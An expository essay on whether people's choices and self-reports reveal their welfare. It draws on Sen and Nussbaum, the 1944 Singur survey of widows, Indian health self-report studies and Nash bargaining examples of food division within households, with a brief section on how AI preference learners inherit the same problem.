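# Self-sacrificing choices under deprivation as evidence of welfare

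## When choices show what is good for the chooser

In self-sacrificing choices under deprivation, people who have little give up part of it for others, such as a child, a husband, a brother or their caste. These choices matter to economists, who commonly judge how well people live by what they choose or how satisfied they say they are. The Indian economist Amartya Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that this practice gives wrong results for many deprived people, particularly women, who often put their families ahead of themselves in what they choose and say. Computer scientists now face the same problem, because many AI systems learn what people want in much the same way.

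Welfare, or well-being, means how well a person's life goes for that person. Nobody can observe it directly, but choices are easy to observe, so the dispute is about when a person's choices can serve as evidence of their welfare.

### What an observer can learn from one choice

A woman chooses between two jobs that differ only in hours and pay. One pays 80,000 dollars a year and leaves time for about seven and a half hours of sleep on a work night. The other pays 140,000 dollars, requires unusual hours and leaves time for about six hours of sleep. She takes the better-paid job. Is she better off than she would have been in the other one?

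The available evidence suggests that people probably tend to choose what they think will make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues described two jobs, one with more pay and the other with more sleep, to patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a national sample of American adults and students at Cornell University. They asked people which job they thought they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers matched for 87% of the Denver patients and 92% of the national sample. The students' answers matched less often, usually because they chose money over happiness. Of the students who saw any difference in happiness between the jobs, 23% expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the higher-paying job, while 1% expected to be happier with more pay but would take the job with more sleep.

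The gap depends heavily on what is at stake. Only 5% of the students' answers conflicted when the choice was between an apple and an orange, compared with 17% for going home to family at Thanksgiving versus saving the airfare, and 38% for following one's interests versus a more practical career. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status explained part of the difference. These conflicts don't make the students irrational, since someone may knowingly trade happiness for purpose, and predicted happiness is only one rough measure of welfare. But an observer who sees only which job the woman took cannot tell why she took it.

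A revealed preference is a ranking of options that economists infer from a person's choices. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, described how easily this turns into a claim about welfare. The observer sees someone choose *x* when *y* was available, records a preference for *x*, gives *x* the higher number and calls that number the person's utility. As long as she does not choose *y* over *x* at another time, she will appear to maximise her own utility in everything she does, whether she is a single-minded egoist or a "raving altruist". This conclusion follows from the definitions, so it does not show whose good she was pursuing. Sen objected that there are other ways to learn about someone's welfare than watching them choose, and that a choice may be a compromise in which the chooser's own welfare is one consideration among several.

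To get from the woman's job to her welfare, an observer needs three conditions to hold:

1. She is aiming at her own good.
2. Her beliefs about the options are true, and her hopes are not unduly low.
3. Her menu, meaning the options she can in fact take, is adequate.

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. The woman, for example, may wrongly believe that six hours of sleep will do her no harm. They conclude that welfare is not the same as getting what one prefers. The points about hopes and menus come mostly from work on poverty.

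Some philosophers reject that conclusion. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that satisfying a person's informed preferences constitutes her welfare rather than indicating it. Someone who holds this view can still accept much of the list. A choice made on false beliefs may satisfy no informed preference, and a person who picks the best of several poor options still lacks most of what she wants. A harder case for this view is a person who has stopped wanting what her circumstances put out of reach, since learning the facts may not make her want it again.

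### Sympathy, commitment and other people's good

Suppose the woman took the night job to pay her younger brother's school fees. Whether that choice is evidence about her own welfare depends on why she is paying. In a 1977 essay, Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that changes one's own welfare, while commitment is choosing for a reason other than one's own welfare, even when the choice reduces it. In Sen's example, you learn that other people are being tortured. If the knowledge makes you sick, that is sympathy. If you feel no worse but think torture is wrong and set out to stop it, you are acting from commitment.

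The sister acts from sympathy if she pays the school fees because her brother's progress delights her, and would stop if it did not. She acts from commitment if she would pay even if it brought her no comfort, because she believes a sister should.

Sen called action based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because a person who relieves another's pain also relieves her own. The choice is therefore still connected to the chooser's good, though more loosely than it might seem. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that such an action must aim to raise the actor's welfare but need not aim to maximize it. The sister may be glad about the fees, but she has still lost sleep and may have had a better option for herself.

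Commitment breaks the connection between choice and welfare. Sen's first definition covered acts that a person believes will leave her worse off than some available alternative. He then widened it to include choices that happen to be best for the chooser when that is not why she makes them. His test is whether she would have chosen the same thing had she expected it not to be best for her. Peacock points out that a committed person may therefore expect her choice to raise, lower or not affect her welfare, so what makes it commitment is her reason, not the size of her loss. An observer cannot tell commitment from sympathy by behaviour alone, because the sympathetic sister and the committed sister transfer the same amount on the same day of each month.

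In his Dewey Lectures of 1984, published as *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen later treated well-being and agency as separate perspectives on a person, neither reducible to the other. A person's agency goals are everything she aims at, including things that do nothing for her own welfare. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, adds that a sense of obligation and ideas of legitimate behaviour influence a person's agency more than they influence anything else about her, and that success as an agent may have little to do with how well one's own life is going. The sister who gets her brother through school has succeeded at something she cared about. It would be insulting to call that an error, but it doesn't prove that she is healthy and rested.

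### Lowered hopes and short menus

People can aim at their own good and still choose in ways that mislead an observer, because they have stopped wanting things they never expected to have. An adaptive preference is a preference shaped by having few or bad options, often without the person noticing. The philosopher Jon Elster's model was the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In Sen's account, the process is sensible from the person's own point of view. People who are used to inequality, and who know of no alternative or have no hope of one, avoid disappointment by limiting their desires to what seems feasible and taking pleasure in "small mercies". Their deprivation then hardly shows up in measures of happiness or satisfied desire, even though they are still underfed or overworked.

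That last claim requires a standard of welfare outside the person's own wants. Sen's standard is capability, meaning a real opportunity to do or be something, such as being well nourished, even if the person doesn't take it. He argues that illness and undernourishment are bad for people whether or not they have formed a view about them.

A sixteen-year-old with a place at school may leave because staying on never seemed like something for people like him. In *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* (LibreTexts), Ingrid Robeyns reports Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could continue in full-time education chose to do so. This is good evidence that hopes follow circumstances across a population, but much weaker evidence about any one school-leaver, who may have weighed the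 options and wanted a wage. Robeyns also cites David Clark's review of research in poor countries, which found only limited support for the idea that such adaptation is widespread.

Constrained choice looks the same from outside as adaptive preference, but it reflects poor options or feared penalties, and what the person wants need not have changed. Suppose a mother works nights because she cannot pay for daytime childcare, and would switch to days immediately if she were offered it. An observer who sees only the two job advertisements and which one she answered will conclude that she likes working nights. The philosopher Serene Khader, whose work Robeyns summarises, also warns that outsiders looking for adaptive preferences tend to find a psychological explanation for what is really a shortage of options.

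Penalties can also come from the chooser's own conscience. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, use the case of Norma, whom they borrow from the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma must divide money between herself and a friend. She cannot bear to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing, so she splits it equally however the task is presented. She would prefer that somebody else decide and give her all of it. Asking whether she would like to hand over the decision does not help, because she would feel responsible for handing it over. No set of options offered to her can include the outcome she wants, which is to receive all the money without being responsible for that result.

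Let *U*(*X*, *x*) be how well off a person is when she faces menu *X* and picks option *x*. Adding to *U* any amount *W*(*X*) that depends only on the menu, such as the strain of having to choose from it, doesn't change which option is best, because *W* is the same for every option in that menu. Two people can therefore make identical choices from every menu while one suffers far more than the other from having to face those menus. Choices can show how the options within a menu rank, but not how bad it is to face that menu, which may be most of what matters for someone who will be blamed whatever she does.

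Bernheim and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment. In some rounds a participant divided money with a partner, and in others a computer picked the division without revealing the alternative. The researchers used participants' choices, together with the feelings they expected each outcome to produce, to estimate what each outcome was worth to them. Participants were better off with any given division when the computer had picked it, and the difference was larger for less equal divisions. Inferring welfare from choices therefore exaggerated how much people gained from the fair split compared with the unfair one, which made them look more content with sharing than they were, and could even reverse the ranking of the two splits. The estimates rest on people's forecasts of their own feelings in a laboratory task, so the amounts may not carry over to family life.

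### Systems that learn from choices

A preference learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or words and acts on the result. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the main varieties. Recommender systems predict which items a user will engage with, on the assumption that those are the items she finds most rewarding. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a set of goals that would explain observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, uses ratings in which people compare possible answers. The system learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and further training makes it more likely to give answers of that kind.

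All of these are based on revealed preference, with one change to allow for human error. Designers assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with some random slips. This accounts for carelessness but not for the sister's school fees or the mother's night shifts, because neither woman is slipping. They make the same choice every month for the same reason, so more data will only make the system more confident in the wrong interpretation.

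Designers use choices mostly because the alternatives are hard to build. "Human values" is too vague a phrase to program, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, whereas preferences already have a mathematical theory. Theorems from the 1940s onwards show that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency can be represented as maximising a single number, which a machine can also do. Using choices also spares designers from deciding what is good for each user, but questions of welfare remain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes learning from human feedback as an economic problem of eliciting preferences and combining them across people, and takes the central welfare question to be whose preferences the system serves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects to an earlier assumption, that preferences are stable enough to infer and then optimise. Designers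 typically make this assumption, although people form some of their preferences while using the system.

### Why choices still deserve some trust

Designers have a better reason than convenience to defer to people's choices. In the classic statement of it, John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly. The woman with the night job knows how she copes with little sleep and what her brother's schooling means to her. A researcher with a questionnaire knows very little of this, and a recommender system has even less information about it.

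Overruling people for their own good also has a bad record. For much of the twentieth century, Australian authorities took Aboriginal children from their families, and many officials defended this as in the children's interest. The government apologised in 2008. Well-meaning outsiders can also go wrong in less brutal ways. According to Khader, they may overlook a shortage of options, miss a trade-off that someone has made between different parts of her own well-being, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class.

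Being overruled is also bad for people in itself. Bernheim and colleagues asked people about measures meant to improve their own behaviour, such as regular reminders about important decisions or stiffer penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early. People expected to feel better, and to benefit more overall, if taking part was voluntary.

People's choices usually agree with what they expect to be good for them. Across all the scenarios that Benjamin and colleagues used, choice and predicted well-being matched 83% of the time, and a person's own predicted well-being was by far the best single predictor of what they would choose. This supports trusting choices, but the evidence comes from American patients, adults and students answering hypothetical questions, many about options that most of the world would be glad to have. It shows that people with decent options mostly choose what they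 think will make them happy, but people who have never had decent options may choose differently. Mill's argument is also weakest for them, because they have no inside knowledge of lives they have never had the chance to see.

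## Widows who rarely reported ill health after the Bengal famine

Some of Sen's best-known evidence that people get used to deprivation comes from rural Bengal, where a famine killed perhaps three million people in 1943. The following year the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health ran a health survey at Singur, near Calcutta, which Lal and Seal published as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). It was the first survey of its kind in India, according to *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017).

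The survey included many widows and widowers, who rated their own health. Nussbaum reports in *Women and Human Development* that 45.6% of the widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", so the 2.5% all chose "ill".

The widowers' figure of 45.6% may be slightly too low, because it may count only those who reported indifferent health, which was by far their most common complaint. If so, adding the widowers who called themselves ill would widen the gap. Sen drew attention to "indifferent" because it is the more subjective of the two answers. Someone with a high fever has good reason to say she is ill, but whether she is in indifferent health depends on how well she expects to feel.

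### From the widows' answers to their welfare

Sen noted that the widows reported much less ill health than the widowers. Indian widows were often short of food and medical care, so they are unlikely to have been healthier, and they probably understated their illness relative to the widowers. Sen attributed this to "quiet acceptance of deprivation and bad fate". Anyone who judged need by dissatisfaction alone would conclude that the widowers needed more help.

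Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the widows' actual health. Let *r* be the percentage of a group who report ill health, *h* the percentage who are in fact unwell, and *e* the reporting error, so that *r* = *h* + *e*. The error is negative if people under-report. Then:

*r*(widowers) − *r*(widows) = [*h*(widowers) − *h*(widows)] + [*e*(widowers) − *e*(widows)]

By Nussbaum's figures, the left side is about 43 percentage points. If the widows were at least as unwell as the widowers, the first bracket on the right is zero or negative, so the reporting errors must differ by at least that much. The widows may have under-reported, the widowers may have exaggerated, or both.

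There is little evidence about the widows' actual health. Nussbaum supports the claim by saying that widows tend to be particularly deprived of basic health and nutrition, but this is a generalization about Indian widows, not a medical finding about those at Singur. Information about Indian widows in general was also limited for a long time. Chen (1997), in *Listening to Widows in Rural India*, drew on interviews with more than 550 widows in nine states and still wrote that "relatively little is known" about how India's 33 million widows lived.

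Famine deaths don't help much either. Sen concluded that the ratio of male to female deaths in 1943 was about the same as in normal years. An earlier survey had suggested that more men died, but the researchers had asked people receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died. Most of the recipients were women, and a married woman usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family, so the method was likely to overstate men's share of the deaths. In normal years, Indian women died at higher rates than men mainly below age 35, so the usual ratio is weak evidence about older widows.

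### Why widowers might have complained more

Nussbaum also mentions a rival explanation. People used to being looked after may be unusually discontented when their carer is gone. A man whose wife had cooked for him and nursed him for thirty years might well feel worse after her death. He might be complaining more than his health justified, or he might be in poor health because he was eating badly. In the second case his answer was accurate, and the first bracket in the equation may explain part of the gap.

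The widowers may also have been older and sicker than the widows. Jensen's *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* cites figures showing that about 55% of Indian women aged sixty and over are widowed, compared with about 15% of men, partly because husbands are on average six years older than their wives. These figures come from long after 1944, but husbands were typically older than their wives then too. Widowers could also remarry more easily than widows, and the healthier ones probably found it easiest. A fair comparison would match widows and widowers by age, and would include married men and women to show what losing a spouse changed.

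Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that in Indian health surveys one member of a household often answers for another. If a widow's brother-in-law answered for her, the lack of complaints may reflect how little he noticed. A widow who answered for herself may still have had her family in mind. Some scholars observed that a typical rural Indian woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible or answer it for her whole family, and concluded that the idea of personal welfare might not apply in such societies. Sen replied that women's views of themselves vary and can change quickly, for example when they take paid work outside the home. He added that inequality often lasts because the people it disadvantages come to accept it, so a lack of protest is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

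Nussbaum also gives only percentages, not the number of widows. If there were forty, 2.5% would be one woman. The result of exactly zero for "indifferent" may also partly reflect how the interviewers recorded widows' answers. In more recent surveys, Indian widows rate their health worse than married women do, so they do not always keep quiet about poor health.

Sen was probably right that the widows were less healthy than their answers suggested, since women in their position are unlikely to have been almost free of ill health a year after a famine. But the survey is weak evidence that resignation was the reason, and it cannot show how much of the gap between widows' and widowers' reports came from widows underreporting.

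### Kerala, Bihar and the United States

Sen described a similar mismatch across whole populations in *Health* (2002), an article in the *British Medical Journal*. Kerala had the highest life expectancy of any Indian state, about 74 years, and the highest literacy, but its people reported far more illness than people anywhere else in India, even within the same age group. Bihar had low life expectancy and terrible schools and medical services, but among the lowest rates of reported illness. Americans reported the same diseases at even higher rates than Keralites. Judging by these reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three and the United States the least healthy.

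Sen's explanation was that people with more schooling and better medical services are better able to recognise their own illnesses. Someone who grows up surrounded by disease, with few clinics nearby, may think a treatable symptom is just part of life. Sen had argued earlier that going to the doctor regularly makes people both healthier and more aware of what is wrong with them.

Not knowing that one is ill differs from the quiet acceptance that Sen saw at Singur. A farmer in Bihar who doesn't know that his cough is tuberculosis lacks information but hasn't lowered his hopes, and he could answer differently once a doctor diagnoses him. A widow who knows she is unwell but thinks it isn't worth mentioning might give the same answer as before, even after seeing a doctor.

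Some of the difference between the states may also be real. Good medical care keeps sick people alive, so a Keralite with diabetes may live with it for decades, while someone in Bihar with the same disease may die early and no longer be counted in the surveys. Kerala could then have more sick people of any given age even if fewer people there fell ill.

Srinivasan and colleagues examined national surveys from 1953–54 to 2014 and found that people in Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal, Punjab and Andhra consistently reported more illness than the national average, while those in Bihar, Assam, Rajasthan, Madhya Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh reported less. The definition of illness changed a great deal over that time. In the 1950s, interviewers counted people as ill if, for instance, they had spent at least 24 hours in bed or could not carry on their normal activities, whereas later surveys counted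 anyone who felt unwell. This change makes the rates hard to compare over time, but because the differences between states persisted despite it, they are less likely to come from the wording of one question.

### Less educated Indians report more illness

If deprivation makes people overlook illness, poor and uneducated people should report less of it than their better-off neighbours. Comparing Kerala with Bihar cannot test this, because the two states differ in many other ways. In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested it on individuals, using three large national surveys conducted between 1995 and 2004. They looked at whether people reported any illness, whether they had been sick in the last 15 days or the last year, and whether they rated their health as poor.

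On all of these measures, people with no education reported worse health than those with the most education. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the odds of reporting any illness were 1.49 times as high for people without schooling, and the odds of reporting sickness in the last 15 days were about 2.5 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 20% of the most educated people reported an illness, odds 1.49 times as high would mean that about 27% of people without schooling did. They also ran their own test on the 2014 national survey and found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness.

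Kerala was an exception. Dilip's analysis of data from 1995–96, as summarised by Srinivasan and colleagues, found that the households that spent the most were 41% more likely to report illness than those that spent the least. Dilip suspected that better access to health care was producing artificial differences between groups. Illness might also have raised some households' spending, because they were paying for treatment.

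Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of self-reports. Their result counts against the strongest version of Sen's view, in which disadvantaged people in general fail to notice or mention that they are ill. But it only shows which group reports more illness, and self-reports can be right about which group is sicker even when much illness goes unreported. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 uneducated people are ill but only half of them say so, while 20 of every 100 educated people are ill and all of them say so. The uneducated group reports more illness, as Subramanian and colleagues found, but the reported difference is 30 to 20 when the true difference is 60 to 20.

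### Checking reports against medical tests

Researchers have to examine people to find out how much illness goes unreported. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, used a 2010 survey in Punjab, Rajasthan, Kerala and Karnataka, focusing on 1,149 people aged 45 to 85. Survey staff asked people whether a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure or chronic lung disease. Staff then took three blood pressure readings and measured how well people could breathe out, though only about half of the full sample had valid results from the breathing test.

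People's answers greatly understated both conditions. Onur and Velamuri estimated how much relying on these answers would bias a researcher's results. Suppose lung disease reduces earnings by 1,000 rupees a month. A researcher comparing people who reported the disease with those who didn't would find a loss of less than 200 rupees, because so many people in the second group would also have it. Economists call this attenuation bias, and it was over 80% for both diseases. The bias can be much larger than the share of sick people who fail to report their illness. In an English study of high blood pressure that Onur and Velamuri describe, the bias was 68%, although under-reporting was 28%.

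People in rich countries often fail to report illness too. When researchers in Ontario linked a household survey to health records, more than half of the people with a recorded condition did not report it, in each of 13 categories of disease. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so someone who rarely sees a doctor has no way of knowing they have it. Such ignorance is a failure of medical care, and it would occur even among people with very high expectations.

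Still, the errors hide inequality. In the English study, richer and poorer people were about equally likely to report high blood pressure, but tests showed that it was more common among poorer people, who were more likely to have it without reporting it. Onur and Velamuri also mention earlier research on five chronic diseases in India that found significant under-reporting among people of low social and economic status, which the researchers attributed to poor access to good health care. This is consistent with Subramanian and colleagues' findings, because poor people can report more illness than rich people overall and still leave more of their illness unreported.

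### How people rate their health in general

Unlike the question about blood pressure, the one at Singur could be answered without a diagnosis. Whether the widows said that their health was indifferent therefore depended more on what they regarded as normal. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) examines answers of this kind from about 34,000 Indians aged sixty and over in the 1995–96 national survey.

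Chen and Mahal assumed that each person has a true level of health, *H*, and a set of thresholds for rating it. People rate their own health as poor if *H* is below the first threshold, and give better ratings as *H* passes the higher ones. A woman who expects little may have low thresholds, and so say she is fine at a level of health that her brother would call poor. To look for such differences, they compared people's ratings with more objective information, such as hospital stays, chronic diseases and disabilities. For example, the survey counted people as visually disabled if they could not see light or could not count the fingers of a hand from ten feet away in daylight.

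Region clearly affected how women rated their health, which supports Sen's warning about comparing Kerala with Bihar. Within regions, though, Chen and Mahal found little evidence that men and women, or people with and without primary schooling, rated the same conditions differently. This is the closest thing to a large-scale test of Sen's reading of Singur, and at first sight it counts against that reading.

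But the method cannot detect whether women lowered all of their thresholds by the same amount, because their answers would look just like those of women who were healthier by that amount. Chen and Mahal acknowledge this limitation. They could detect an uneven shift, for example if women were slow to call their health poor but as quick as men to call it excellent. A lifetime of expecting less might well shift every threshold together, so the lack of a visible difference between men and women doesn't rule out Sen's explanation.

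The best support for Sen comes from a much more deprived group, the Paniya, a tribal people in the Wayanad district of Kerala. Larocque, Mohindra and colleagues (2007) surveyed 3,352 households there in 2003 for *Is the "good" self-reported health of Paniya tribes (Wayanad, Kerala, India) misleading*. Among the Paniya, 19% said their health was poor, compared with 24% of people in other groups. They also followed 543 households for a year using health diaries, which recorded an average of 6.6 episodes of illness for the Paniya and 8.5 for the others. Yet 84% of Paniya households were below the poverty line, compared with 38% of the rest, and 52% had no toilet, compared with 6%.

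Larocque and colleagues concluded that the Paniya's good ratings were misleading. They are probably right, although they inferred poor health from poor living conditions and did not medically examine anyone. A group whose members die young will also have fewer old people, and so less illness to report. The result is compatible with the national pattern because the Paniya are a small group at the very bottom and would barely affect an average across all uneducated Indians.

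But when the researchers asked members of one Paniya community to judge the wellbeing of its households, they described about 91% of the households as miserable. So the Paniya had not come to accept their situation by wanting less. They may instead have had a different idea of what counts as being ill, perhaps because coughs, fevers and aches were so common around them.

### Which reports to distrust

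How misleading a self-report can be depends heavily on the question. Sen himself gave the patient the final word on pain, since no outside observer can sensibly say that you are in pain if you feel none. A widow's answer about whether her back hurts deserves more trust than her answer about whether her health is good, provided she answers for herself and feels free to complain.

People's reports of diagnosed disease omit much of the disease that medical tests find, in Canada and England as well as in India. The available comparisons suggest that poor people's reports omit more, and the main cause seems to be that nobody has examined them.

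General ratings are harder to correct, because there is no test for being in "indifferent" health. They are good enough to show that uneducated Indians are generally less healthy than educated ones, but they probably understate the difference, and they can rank whole states or very isolated groups in the wrong order. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of this error comes from lowered expectations. The gap of 43 points at Singur is a poor guide, since the gap between the Paniya and their neighbours was only five points, and Chen and Mahal found little difference between men and women.

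## Wives who take the smaller share of food and care

It is hard to find out how a family divides its food and medical care, because most surveys record what a household buys and not who gets it. In many Indian homes, the woman who cooks the meal serves her husband, his parents and the children, and then eats what is left. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Sen tried to explain how families arrive at such divisions and why the women who lose by them often help to keep them going.

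### Whether a wife has a welfare of her own

Sen first had to answer scholars, including Veena Das and Ralph Nicholas, who doubted that the idea of personal welfare means much to a rural Indian woman, since she may not understand a question about her own welfare or may answer about her whole family's instead. If they were right, it would make little sense to say that she is worse off than her husband.

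Sen agreed that women often respond in this way, but rejected the conclusion. He pointed out that women's views of themselves can change. He also argued that a wife who thinks only of her family helps to preserve an unequal division, and that inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived". Drawing on the ideas of capability and agency, he added that hunger and illness harm her even if she has never thought about her own welfare, and that a wife who succeeds in doing her duty may still fare badly herself.

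The point about hunger and illness matters most, because a blood test can show that a woman is anaemic even if she has no notion of her personal welfare. The point about allies is more limited. It means that a wife's silence cannot be cited as proof of equality, but somebody still has to measure who gets what.

Recent surveys support Sen's claim that women's views of themselves can change. Sonalde Desai, of India's National Council of Applied Economic Research (NCAER), compared 2011–12 interviews with about 18,000 women in their twenties to 2022–24 interviews with a similar number. Among married women without jobs, the share who said they would be happy to work if they found a suitable job rose from 73% to 80%. These women could evidently say what they wanted, though some may have wanted the wage for their families.

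The older observation still has some force. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Reflections on discrimination against women and mental distress in India*, a researcher who held 30 group discussions about well-being with Indian women reports that they rarely mentioned mental health and spoke instead of fatigue, silence and their responsibility for holding the family together. Das and Nicholas would have expected the answer about family, but the women who spoke of fatigue were describing their own condition.

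### How couples divide what they have

A husband and wife usually both gain from living together, but they have competing claims on what the household produces. Sen called this a cooperative conflict. Economists had mostly assumed the conflict away. Paul Samuelson treated the family as if it somehow divided its goods in the best possible way, and Gary Becker argued that its choices would match the wishes of an altruistic head, even if that head lacked absolute power.

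Around 1980 other economists began to treat the household as a bargaining problem. The couple can rule out any arrangement if another would make one of them better off and neither worse off. Every remaining arrangement is better for both than a breakdown of cooperation, but switching between them helps one at the other's expense. Sen thought this approach much more realistic, but he objected that these economists assumed people see their own interests clearly and ignored people's ideas about who deserves what. He proposed three influences on the outcome and claimed only a direction for each, other things being equal.

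A wife's share depends partly on her fallback position, meaning how she would fare if cooperation broke down. The worse her fallback, the worse the deal she will get while the marriage lasts. Frequent pregnancy, little schooling and a lack of property weaken her position. Sen noted that threats, including violence, can weaken it further.

Perceived interest, or what a person takes to be good for her, also matters, and it may leave out much of her welfare. If a wife attaches little value to her own health when she thinks about her interests, she will settle for an arrangement that does little for it.

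The third influence is perceived contribution. Whoever the family thinks contributes more to its prosperity gets a better deal, whether or not the family is right. People tend to judge contributions by the money someone brings in rather than the hours they work. Yet a man can spend all day in the fields only because somebody has cooked his food, carried it out to him and looked after the children.

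The family members may not experience any of this as bargaining. Sen pointed out that a division may seem natural and legitimate to everyone involved, including the person who fares worst, even when it looks to an outsider like the stronger party getting its way.

### Ten units of food

Sen did not say how strong these influences are or give a formula for the outcome, so the following example is not his. It uses a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, under which two people choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. A person's gain is whatever they get beyond their fallback.

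A couple have ten units of food to divide. If they separated, he would have 4 units and she would have 1. Let *w* be the amount she gets, so that he gets 10 − *w*. His gain is (10 − *w*) − 4, or 6 − *w*, and hers is *w* − 1. They maximise:

(6 − *w*)(*w* − 1) = −*w*² + 7*w* − 6

The product is largest where its slope, 7 − 2*w*, is zero, so *w* = 3.5. She gets 3.5 units and he gets 6.5. Their fallbacks add up to 5 units, and each gets half of the remaining 5. An equal split of all the food would give gains of 1 and 4, whose product is 4, less than the 6.25 here.

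Now suppose that her brother promises to take her in if the marriage fails, which raises her fallback to 3. The product becomes:

(6 − *w*)(*w* − 3) = −*w*² + 9*w* − 18

Its slope is 9 − 2*w*, which is zero at *w* = 4.5. She eats one unit more than before without going to her brother's house. Nash offered his rule as a reasonable settlement. Sen found it more plausible as a prediction, since it is hardly just to offer someone worse terms because she has nowhere else to go.

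To see the effect of perceived interest, put her fallback at 1 again, but suppose that she gives a weight of 0.8 to her own food and 0.2 to her husband's. He still thinks only of his own. She now values a division at:

0.8*w* + 0.2(10 − *w*) = 2 + 0.6*w*

She judges a breakdown with the same weights. She would have 1 unit and he would have 4, so its value to her is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. Her perceived gain is therefore 2 + 0.6*w* − 1.6, or 0.4 + 0.6*w*, and the couple maximise:

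(6 − *w*)(0.4 + 0.6*w*) = −0.6*w*² + 3.2*w* + 2.4

The slope, 3.2 − 1.2*w*, is zero when *w* = 3.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 2.7. She gets 0.8 units less than in the first case, although the food and both fallbacks are the same. When a unit moves from her plate to his, he counts a full unit gained and she counts only 0.6 lost, so the rule shifts food towards him.

She gets less food because she cares about his share and he doesn't care about hers. If he also gave a weight of 0.2 to her food, his perceived gain would be 0.8(6 − *w*) + 0.2(*w* − 1), or 4.6 − 0.6*w*. The product would then be largest at *w* = 3.5, the same amount she got when each of them cared only about their own food.

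The arithmetic also doesn't determine what the weight of 0.2 represents. It might be sympathy, in which case his good dinner makes her life better and offsets part of her loss. Or she may have learned to count his food as her own good even though it does nothing for her, and she would be just as hungry in either case.

Nash's rule does not account for perceived contribution. A simple way to include it is to divide the surplus of 5 units in proportion to what the couple believe each of them contributes. If both believe that he contributes 60%, she gets her fallback of 1 unit plus 40% of the surplus, or 3 units instead of 3.5.

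### How one bad deal leads to another

Suppose the couple agree that he will take a training course while she stays at home with the children. He gets more interesting work and skills that would support him if the marriage ended. If this raises his fallback from 4 to 5 while hers stays at 1, the surplus shrinks to 4 units and her food falls from 3.5 to 3. If his new skills also raised the family's total to 11 units, she would still get 3.5, but he would get 7.5.

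Sen called this process feedback transmission. Work that is more rewarding now also tends to improve a person's bargaining position later, so the process does not require anyone to plan ahead. It can also pass from one generation to the next, when parents educate sons for paid work and daughters for housework.

Paid work outside the home could interrupt the process, since it may improve all three influences. Sen quoted Zarina Bhatty's 1980 study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad. Most said their families treated them better because of their earnings, and a majority had more say in spending. Maria Mies found much less benefit among the lace makers of Narsapur, who worked at home. Their lace sold on the world market, but they regarded making it as a spare-time activity that supplemented their husbands' real work, and they could not bargain for a fair wage. Whether the family can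 see that a woman is earning seems to matter, but both studies describe women who already had the work and cannot show how they would have fared without it.

Sen also compared large regions in 1980. In Africa outside the north, women's rate of economic activity was 65% of men's, and women lived 7% longer than men. In southern Asia the rate was 34% of men's, and women's lives were about 1% shorter. But in northern Africa the rate was only 16% of men's, and women still lived 5% longer. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only five regions that differ in many other ways, and Sen drew no firm conclusion from it.

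More recent Indian figures suggest that schooling alone does not change the division of work. According to NCAER's *IHDS Research Digest March 2026* (2026), rural women aged 25 to 29 averaged 8.9 years of schooling in 2022–24, up from 4.2 in 2004–05. Yet the share of women aged 25 to 59 who worked barely changed, from 55% to 54%. Around 78% of women cooked regularly, compared with 5% of men, and men were still more likely to control the household's money. In Sen's terms, these women may have gained a better fallback but little in perceived contribution.

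### How much women get to eat

Women in India commonly eat last, though this need not mean eating less, since a cook can put her own portion aside first. Hathi, Coffey and colleagues (2021), in *When women eat last*, report that 36% of women in a national Indian survey in 2005 said the women in their household ate after the men. When researchers went back to the same households in 2011, the figure was about a quarter. The custom varies widely by region. Chamois, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Women’s Right to Food*, a briefing for UNICEF, put it at almost 60% in rural Uttar Pradesh and about 30% in Delhi, with no clear fall between 2011 and 2016. But the later survey was by telephone, and some women may have spoken more freely than they would have face to face.

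In some families, girls also eat after boys. Ghatak, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Who eats last?*, surveyed educationally backward areas of four Indian states and found this custom in almost 28% of households. It was less common among Scheduled Tribes and in families with higher incomes.

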